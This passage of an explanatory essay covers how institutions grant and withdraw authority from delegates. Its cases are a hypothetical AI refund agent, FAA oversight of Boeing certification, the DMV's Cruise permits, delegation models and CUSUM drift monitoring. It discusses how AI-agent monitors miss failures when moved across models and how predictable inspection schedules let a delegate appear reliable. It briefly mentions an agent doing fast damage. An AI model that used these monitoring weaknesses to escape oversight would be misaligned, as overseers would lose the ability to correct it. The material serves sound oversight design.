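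A trial gives the agent real authority over a limited range. The retailer could raise the limit to $200, have someone check each decision on claims between $100 and $200, and return to $100 if three of the first 50 are wrong. An agent that still got 13.5% of these claims wrong would fail about 97% of the time, and its wrong payments would total at most $600 by the time the third error ended the trial. An agent with a 2% error rate would fail about 8% of the time. Passing would justify only the $200 limit, so the retailer would need a second trial before raising it to $375.

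Simulation is faster, since the retailer can run last year's large claims through the agent in an afternoon, along with invented claims that copy fraudsters' latest stories. If the agent does badly, the retailer has good reason to stop there, but doing well is weaker evidence because the test includes only the frauds somebody thought of. The retailer could therefore use simulation to reject agents, supervised operation to find out whether they agree with experienced staff, and a trial to see what happens when real money is at stake.

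### Boeing's certificates

Before an aircraft maker can deliver a new plane in the United States, someone must certify that it matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a unit of Boeing employees issue these airworthiness certificates on its behalf. The FAA supervises the unit, but Boeing pays the employees, and they may feel pressure to pass an aircraft that is due for delivery.

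The FAA took this power back for two aircraft types and later returned it:

| Date | Change | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2019 | The FAA issues all 737 MAX certificates | Two crashes, and doubts about Boeing's quality control |
| February 15, 2022 | The FAA issues all 787 certificates | Production faults |
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing and the FAA issue certificates for both types in alternating weeks | A review of Boeing's production quality |
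| July 20, 2026 | Boeing issues all certificates for both types | Comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's |

The FAA first took back a smaller part of Boeing's authority over the 787. Daily Times' *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight* reports that in early 2021 the agency retained the authority to issue certificates for four individual aircraft and said it could extend this to others. The FAA never took away all of Boeing's delegated work. It reserved the final airworthiness and export certificates for these two types, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*.

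The FAA described its conditions for returning authority to Boeing in vague terms that an inspector could not measure. In 2019 it said it would keep issuing the 737 MAX certificates itself until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". In 2022 its administrator asked for "a systemic fix to their production processes" on the 787, Business Recorder reported.

In August 2023, FAA officials asked to give the power back to Boeing. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, examined this request in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for the decision, but it could not produce any and referred them to Boeing's own approach to showing that its production was stable.

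The auditors ran a regression on 737 inspection data from the official who drafted the request. They found that the average number of problems per final inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more problems per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The rise could also mean that inspectors had become more thorough, but either way the data did not show the steady improvement in Boeing's aircraft that the official had seen. For the 787, the FAA had carried out only three inspections before the request.

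The managers behind the request also did not know that another FAA group was investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's certification staff. Of the 34 complaints the auditors reviewed, 15 had gone unresolved for more than a year. The complaints were relevant because managers considered the final inspection the point where such pressure was most likely. While the FAA did the inspections, it made Boeing schedule them. Boeing could previously submit a plane to its own staff without notice.

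On January 5, 2024, while the request was still awaiting approval from senior officials, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only FAA employees could issue 737 MAX certificates, so FAA employees must have passed it in the final check. Taking back the power to issue certificates had changed who did the last inspection, but the error happened earlier, when workers closed the door plug without all its bolts.

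The auditors recommended that the FAA set specific and measurable criteria for returning the power, and the FAA agreed. Its two later announcements do not give any such criteria. The FAA (2025) based the partial return on a review of production quality, and added that the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. This was a sensible use of their time after the door-plug accident.

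### What the alternating weeks tested

FAA managers had told the auditors that they could not judge Boeing's new protections against pressure until Boeing's staff did final inspections again. Alternating weeks meant the FAA could judge them without handing over every aircraft. Boeing's staff did the inspections one week, and FAA staff inspected planes from the same factories the next. The retailer could do the same by having the agent decide claims between $100 and $375 one week and clerks decide them the next.

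After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said that the findings were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. This is much better evidence than the three 787 inspections of 2023. If Boeing's staff had been lenient, they would probably have reported fewer faults. But the FAA did not publish the number of faults or say how large a difference it would have accepted.

The schedule also weakened the comparison, because Boeing's staff knew in advance which weeks were theirs and could take special care in them. If aircraft with more faults had gone through in those weeks, lenient Boeing inspectors could have reported as many faults as stricter inspectors did in the other weeks. Assigning each aircraft to one side at random shortly before its inspection would have been fairer, though harder to organise. The comparison couldn't reveal faults that neither side's inspectors could see,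 such as a missing bolt behind a panel, because both sides would miss them.

*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production in steps over the past year, from 38 aircraft to 47. Some of the test evidence therefore comes from a period of slower production, and faster production may put more pressure on the people who sign the certificates. The FAA still inspects and audits Boeing's production, but it no longer has weeks when it issues the certificates itself, so it can't compare its own with Boeing's.

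### Cruise in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, held all three. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

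On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

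Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. In September 2024 it announced a return to two cities south of San Francisco, first with people driving the cars to map the streets, and later with up to five cars driving themselves under supervision. This restored no authority, because Cruise had never lost the permit it was using. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

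Under the rule then in force, a suspension of testing lasted until the DMV verified that the company had corrected the problem (California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*). To get that far, Cruise would have needed staff, cars and perhaps years of supervised driving, with no fares from driverless rides in the meantime. A long reinstatement process gives a regulator more evidence, but the delegate has to be willing to fund it. It is unclear from GM's stated reasons whether a shorter process would have changed its decision.

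### California's smaller restrictions

California's revised rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, do allow smaller cuts. Under the text published by the California DMV, it can restrict a deployment permit when a problem does not require full suspension. It may reduce:

- the number of vehicles operating each day in some or all of the permitted area;
- the permitted area, types of road or weather;
- the hours of operation.

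It may also require a test driver or support staff in the car. The California DMV can impose the same restrictions on testing permits, and in both cases it can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard.

It is less clear whether the California DMV can limit speed. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) includes speed limits among the new powers. The rules themselves do not list speed, but their list of restrictions is open-ended, so the DMV can probably limit it.

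To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Once satisfied, the DMV must lift the restriction and cannot keep it in place merely out of caution. The new rule on suspended testing permits looks weaker than the old one. It stops testing until the company "has described" how it addressed the problem, and no longer mentions verification by the DMV. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether the DMV accepts a description without checking it.

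The DMV could now order the kind of fleet cut it had to request from Cruise in August 2023. A smaller restriction may not have been enough that October, however. A smaller fleet puts fewer people at risk, but the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise's data to decide when to lift the cut, and it had just accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. When a principal doubts the delegate's honesty, it needs evidence from another source before it can restore any authority.

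Lifting a restriction lets a company resume what its permit already allowed. To go beyond the permit, for example by operating in a new area or on a different type of road, the company must submit an amended application and pay $3,275. It can raise a deployed vehicle's top speed by up to 15 miles per hour without an amended application. In the terms used for the refund agent, lifting a restriction restores effective authority, while an amendment raises the ceiling.

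A new entrant making a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy. By the same arithmetic as for the refund agent, if a car drove 50,000 miles without a certain kind of crash, the maker could be 95% confident that such crashes happen less than once every 16,700 miles or so. That is useful for assessing the risk of minor collisions, but very little use for an accident as rare as the one in October 2023.

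The state also has a rule for expansions that don't yet have a track record. A company that wants to expand driverless testing must first test the expansion with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Makers of heavy trucks can count some miles driven in other states, but only if the conditions are the same or comparable in features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. The retailer could apply the same standard to its small refunds, counting them towards a higher limit only if large claims came from similar customers, with similar documents and a similar share of fraud.

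A robotaxi company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company may therefore be unable to put its cars back in service even after the DMV agrees to lift a restriction.

### When discretion does not come back

Economists have asked whether a principal might withdraw a delegate's freedom for good even if the delegate has done nothing unexpected. In the model that Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, analyse, the answer is yes. It describes an organisation that has to rely on a manager to judge which projects to fund, under these assumptions:

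- In each period, the principal openly chooses either to freeze projects, which gives both sides nothing, or to let the manager decide.
- One project arrives per period. It is good with a fixed probability and bad otherwise, and only the manager can tell which.
- The principal gains from good projects and loses from bad ones, but the manager wants to adopt them all.
- The principal cannot bind itself to keep promises about the future.

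The manager will turn down a bad project today only in return for more freedom later, including the freedom to adopt some bad projects. Suppose a bad project is worth 1 to the manager, who values a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit now. The promised freedom must then be worth at least 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, if it comes next period, and about 1.23 if it comes a period later.

The freedom the principal owes the manager grows like a loan with interest, and eventually the principal would be better off ending the arrangement than keeping the promise. The manager knows this and won't believe a promise of more freedom than that. The best they can do is agree on a limited budget of freedom, which grows when the manager holds back and shrinks with each project adopted. Good projects also use up the budget, because the principal can't tell them from bad ones.

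Eventually, a run of projects exhausts the budget. The principal then moves to a stricter regime and permanently withdraws the manager's earlier freedom. It does so because it has run out of believable rewards for restraint, even though it hasn't caught the manager doing anything wrong. In *The Burden of Past Promises*, Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014) find a similar path in a related model, where a firm becomes more rigid over time and its profits decline.

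The result depends heavily on the principal being unable to check. The FAA could inspect Boeing's aircraft itself and compare the findings, so it did not have to reward Boeing's restraint by overlooking bad planes later. The refund agent fits the model even less well, since it has no preference for paying every claim. The sales department fits better. If finance relied on sales to judge which refunds were justified, it might get strict decisions in spring only by tolerating loose ones in summer. If finance sampled the refunds itself, it could avoid that bargain and would have a reason to raise the limit again when the sample improved.

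## How quickly should an institution tighten its limits?

When finance samples the refund agent's decisions, a few extra errors could mean that the agent has got worse, or they could be due to chance. If the retailer cuts the limit as soon as it sees them, it will sometimes send 40 claims a day to staff unnecessarily, but if it waits until it is certain, it will pay more wrong refunds. Statisticians first studied this choice in factories, where stopping a working machine wastes money and running a faulty one ruins the goods.

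### Detection delay and false alarms

The *detection delay* is the number of decisions the agent makes between getting worse and the alarm. The *false-alarm interval* is the average number of decisions before an alarm when the agent is still as good as at launch. The retailer wants a short delay and a long interval, but a more sensitive alarm shortens both.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the tradeoff between fast detection and false alarms with a stream of random numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. With an alarm threshold of 2, the test detects the rise 60 numbers later. A threshold of 1 would detect a change sooner, but here it would have set off a false alarm at the 112th number.

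### The CUSUM test

The oldest method compares each new batch of results with a fixed limit and ignores earlier batches, so it can be slow to detect a small change (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total across batches. Hospitals were among its early users outside industry. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), researchers adapted it to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

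For the refund agent, the test asks whether each result fits better with a 6% error rate or a 2% one:

- an error adds ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) = 1.099
- a correct decision adds ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98) = −0.042

The retailer then follows four steps:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. Check a decision as the agent made it, before anyone corrects it, and add its score.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that a long good record can't offset later errors.
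4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches the threshold.

It takes 27 correct decisions to cancel what one error adds to the total. At the 2% rate, errors come about 50 decisions apart, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 6% they come about 17 apart, and the total climbs. The total needs at least seven errors to reach a threshold of 6.91, with no more than 18 correct decisions in total between them. With eight errors, there could be up to 45 correct decisions.

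At the 6% rate, the average gain per decision is:

0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.04167 ≈ 0.02675

The approximate delay is the threshold divided by this gain. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives e raised to the power of the threshold as a guaranteed minimum for the false-alarm interval.

| Threshold | Approximate delay | Guaranteed average false-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|
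| ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 | 258 decisions (2.6 days) | At least 1,000 decisions (10 days) |
| ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 | 344 decisions (3.4 days) | At least 10,000 decisions (100 days) |

The higher threshold makes the guaranteed interval ten times as long but adds only 86 decisions to the delay.

### What the figures leave out

The delay formula omits two small effects. The last error usually carries the total past the threshold, which lengthens the delay, and the floor at zero shortens it. Together, these effects make the delays about 20 decisions shorter than the table shows. Individual delays also vary widely. In the example from Xie and colleagues, the formula gives a delay of 400, but the alarm came after 60. The retailer's alarm could easily come after 100 decisions or 400.

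The false-alarm figures are guaranteed minimums. When errors are rare, as they are here, each decision carries little information and the true interval is much longer. A closer approximation for the lower threshold gives an average of about 78,000 decisions, or just over two years, before a false alarm. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the retailer would still have about a 37% chance of one in the first year.

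Both calculations assume that decisions are independent and that the error rate jumps from 2% to 6%. The total tends to fall at error rates below about 3.7%, so if the rate rose only to 3%, the alarm might take years. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work noting that a test built for the wrong change can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm. The retailer could keep a second total designed to detect a smaller rise.

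The delay also depends on how many decisions someone checks. If staff check all 100 each day, the agent makes about 10 extra errors before the alarm. If a manager checks 20 every Friday, checking 258 decisions takes 13 weeks, and the agent makes about 360 extra errors. Using a model to help with the checking may save some time. In a question-answering test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the error risk passed its permitted level at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, and adding a model's predictions brought it forward to about step 500.

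A monitoring baseline set on one language model may not work for another. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a CUSUM-based monitor on healthy runs of one model and applied it to a second. It raised false alarms on 75% of the second model's healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance, but worked well after recalibration on that model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that CUSUM rules developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the retailer can keep its 2% standard but should check again that its monitoring measures errors correctly.

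### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on the harm per error and the cost of an unnecessary restriction. Suppose the agent drifts once a year. A false alarm leads to a $100 limit for five days, which costs $240 a day in staff time, or $1,200. The yearly cost is then:

extra errors before the alarm × harm per error + false alarms × $1,200

The retailer might pay $20 or $200 for each error, while an agent that pays suppliers' invoices might lose $2,000. Using the closer false-alarm estimates, the yearly costs would be:

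| Threshold | $20 per error | $200 per error | $2,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | $5,980 | $7,220 | **$19,600** |
| ln 1,000 | $770 | **$2,630** | $21,200 |
| ln 10,000 | **$330** | $2,810 | $27,600 |

Each tenfold increase in harm lowers the best threshold by ln 10, so the alarm comes about 86 decisions earlier. Increasing the cost of an unnecessary restriction has the opposite effect. At $200 per error, the two higher thresholds cost nearly the same, so the retailer doesn't need to estimate the harm very precisely.

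Irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence because the retailer can lift a mistaken restriction tomorrow but may never recover a wrong payment. A one-day restriction is worth imposing when:

probability of drift × loss it would prevent > cost of the restriction

If the agent has drifted, its four extra errors cost the retailer $800 a day. Restricting the agent costs $240, so the retailer should do it when it thinks drift is at least 30% likely. If it could recover half of the $800 later, it could wait until drift was 60% likely. If the suspected fault could leak customer records at a cost of $100,000, a 0.24% chance of that would be enough to justify the restriction.

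With such a low threshold, though, the system would be restricted almost all the time. It makes more sense to remove its access to the records in advance, especially since an agent can do the damage in seconds, as at PocketOS. Simple checks can also catch some faults without a statistical judgement. Dubey compared a monitor with a simple program that recalculated an agent's stated total from the data it had received. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%.

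### Oscillation

A rule that reacts quickly can make the limit swing back and forth. Suppose the agent's true error rate stays at 4% and staff check 100 decisions a week. The retailer cuts the limit to $100 whenever more than four are wrong and restores it otherwise. While the lower limit is in force, the 100 include the agent's recommendations on larger claims. Five or more will be wrong in 37% of weeks by chance alone, so the limit will change about 24 times a year even though the error rate stays the same. Under a system like ACCA, each change would also cancel approvals waiting for payment.

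Separate thresholds for cutting and restoring the limit reduce this problem, as do minimum durations:

| Rule for restoring the $375 limit | Changes a year if the error rate stays at 4% | Average wait after a real recovery to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% or fewer wrong | 24 | 1.1 weeks |
| 2% or fewer wrong | 15 | 1.5 weeks |
| 2% or fewer wrong, after at least four weeks | 10 | 4.5 weeks |
| 2% or fewer wrong, two weeks in a row | 4 | 3.7 weeks |

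The rule for cutting the limit is the same in every row, so the retailer responds equally fast when the agent gets worse. Requiring two consecutive good samples works better here than a four-week minimum, because it reduces the number of changes further and a recovered agent regains its higher limit sooner. However, an agent stuck at 4% would spend 89% of the year under the lower limit, compared with 37% under the first rule. A formal review should decide whether a steady 4% justifies that restriction.

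A cooling-off period, like the cooldown in a governance graph, can also help. If the retailer required eight weeks between restorations, it could restore the limit at most seven times in a year. It should not delay cuts in the same way, or a failing agent could keep its full authority just because the last cut was recent.

Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, tested a gap between the thresholds for signalling "out of control" and "back in control". In 10,000 simulated runs, a wider gap produced fewer false signals but also fewer correct ones, because the test gave no signal while the total was between the two thresholds. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses a similar neutral band to score whether an AI agent's conversations have drifted.

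Resetting the total after every alarm can make one problem look like several. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) simulates a process that is faulty from time 20 to time 60. A test that reset after each alarm raised four separate alarms, while one that kept a running total with a cap gave a single continuous signal from time 33 to 66. Without the cap, the signal lasted until 86 because the total had climbed higher and took longer to fall. The refund agent's total should also have a cap, or a month of errors could count against the agent for more than a month after it had recovered.

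None of these rules will stop a swing that the restriction itself causes. If fraudsters leave when the limit falls to $100 and return when it rises to $375, both samples are accurate, and the retailer has to deal with the fraud.

### How long can a drifting system run?

CUSUM is designed for a sudden change. For gradual decline, Azevedo offers a law for the *autonomy time*, which is how long a system can run on average before its quality falls below the required level:

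autonomy time = (best achievable quality − required quality − loss from complexity) ÷ rate of decline

The loss from complexity reflects how much the work varies from case to case. In his software-delivery example, the best achievable quality is 0.86, the requirement is 0.75 and the loss from complexity is 0.046, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. Quality declines by 0.012 per period, so the system can run for about 5.3 periods. If complexity causes no extra loss for the refund agent, its accuracy would fall from 98% to the required 96% in four months, at half a percentage point a month.

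The law assumes that quality starts at its best achievable level and then declines at a constant average rate, with random variation around it. If the decline is small relative to the variation, the formula does not give a useful average. It also does not predict sudden drops, such as one after a model update.

Azevedo treats the autonomy time as the longest acceptable gap between human interventions. This is too long, because in his model random variation takes quality below the requirement before the average time in more than half of cases. In his simulations, doubling the rate of decline roughly halved the time, as the law predicts, but the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. Correcting for this would reduce 5.3 periods to about 4.4. Small errors in the inputs also matter. If the best achievable quality were 0.84 instead of 0.86, the uncorrected time would fall to 3.7 periods.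 The retailer could use the law to set a rough review schedule, with a good margin, and rely on CUSUM to detect sudden changes.

### The case for stable rules

Stable rules let people plan. The retailer can't hire a clerk each time it lowers the limit and dismiss them two weeks later. Customers also need to know whether a refund will take a minute or a week.

Stability also makes promises believable. A supplier will spend money on improving the agent only if it expects the retailer to restore the higher limit on the agreed terms. If finance changes the test whenever the agent is about to pass, the supplier has little reason to try. In a related problem, Lipnowski and Ramos found that a principal that could not commit itself eventually had no believable rewards left to offer for restraint.

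Frequent changes also encourage workarounds. Staff may learn to split a $250 refund into three payments, or a well-meaning manager may lend the agent a login with wider access. These habits can outlast the restriction, and they make the records the retailer needs for its next decision less reliable. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown, and a permanently low limit could encourage the same habits.

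The case for tightening limits quickly is that losses grow with every decision the agent makes. Fraudsters who find a story that works will reuse it before the next quarterly review. The agent also works faster than the committees that supervise it, so a delay that would be tolerable with a human clerk may be far too long.

Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet describe a similar trade-off in government. On the conventional view, an agency such as a central bank can respond quickly, while a divided legislature may fail to agree even on desirable changes. The legislature gives up direct control in return for this speed.

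### Delegation in a changing world

Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, show how a stable grant of power can produce quick adjustment. They model a legislature that can change a law only if members on both the left and the right agree. The result of a policy depends on the state of the world:

outcome = policy + state of the world

The model has two periods. The state is zero in the first, and in the second it moves up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability, which everyone sees. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one that member prefers, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

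In one of their examples, the left member wants an outcome of 0, the right member wants 2, and the existing law is at 1.5. The shock is 0.5 either way. Since any change in the law would make one of them worse off, the law stays where it is, and the second outcome is either 1 or 2. Now suppose they delegate to an agency that prefers 1.5 and adjusts policy to keep the outcome there. Their expected losses over the two periods are:

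| | Left member | Right member |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed law | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| Agency adjusts policy | 4.50 | 0.50 |

Both members gain from delegating, even though they disagree about where policy should be. They can't get the same result by promising to adjust the law themselves, because if the shock moves the outcome to 2, the right member has exactly what it wants and will block the correction. Delegation solves this because the other member can veto any attempt by the right member to take back the agency's power.

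The retailer's sales and finance departments could make a similar bargain. Before they know whether the next change will favour higher or lower limits, they could give an operations manager standing authority to move the limit between $100 and $375 according to agreed tests. The manager's authority would stay the same as the limit changed with the evidence.

The model supports giving this authority to a reliable overseer. It doesn't support making the refund agent's own authority hard to withdraw, because the agency in the model responds to drift but does not drift itself. The overseer also has to be acceptable to both sides. In the example, the members will grant full discretion only to an agency whose preferred outcome is between about 1.39 and 1.54.

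Whoever writes the limits on that discretion can also use them for its own benefit. Callander and Krehbiel find that the legislature's median member, who proposes the law, will usually restrict the agency to move outcomes in its own favour. If the median member prefers an outcome below 1 and the agency prefers 1.5, the median member would cap policy at about 1.63. After a downward shock, the agency would need a policy of 2 to keep the outcome at 1.5, but under the cap the outcome would fall to 1.13. The right member would lose everything it gained from delegation. If the retailer's finance team drafted the operations manager's powers, it might allow quick cuts and make increases nearly impossible.

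The model is a mathematical argument, not a test of real institutions. Everyone in the model can see the shocks, whereas the retailer has to infer drift from errors that may be due to chance. But the model shows that an institution can move a limit while the power to adjust it stays stable, so people who want speed and people who want stability may be arguing about different things.

### Fast limits, slower review

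The retailer should probably impose a temporary limit quickly, then carry out a slower formal review. The alarm should trigger only a limit that the retailer has already listed in its rules. Within five days, staff should check a fresh sample and lift the limit if the alarm was false. If the agent has got worse, the limit should stay while reviewers look for the cause. Changes to the tests and permanent rules should wait for the review.

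If the review takes 30 days and the institution sets no temporary limit, the agent makes 120 extra errors, which cost $24,000 at $200 each. With a temporary limit, the agent makes about 10 extra errors before the alarm, and staff then handle the larger claims for the remaining 27 days. Those errors and the staff time cost about $8,600 in total, if the staff catch every extra error.

They won't catch every one, but if they caught half, the cost would be about $19,600, still less than doing nothing. Below about 30%, the temporary limit would cost more than it saved, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught a smaller share than that. So before the retailer relies on a quick cut, it should test whether the people who take over the work do it better than the agent. If they don't, delaying payments or stopping one type of claim may be better.

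As with ACCA, an attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose, here by submitting dozens of confusing claims. The five-day check limits the damage but won't prevent a second attempt. Raising the threshold would make the attack harder, but it would also lengthen the delay when the drift is real.

Supporters of stable rules can also object that temporary limits tend to stay in place, which is why each one needs an owner and a review date. A harder objection is that managers who believe they can always cut the limit within three days may grant the agent more authority at the start and test it less. That might be reasonable for $200 refunds, where three days of extra errors cost about $2,400, but it would be reckless for an agent that can delete the customer database, because the first error could do all the damage before the alarm went off.
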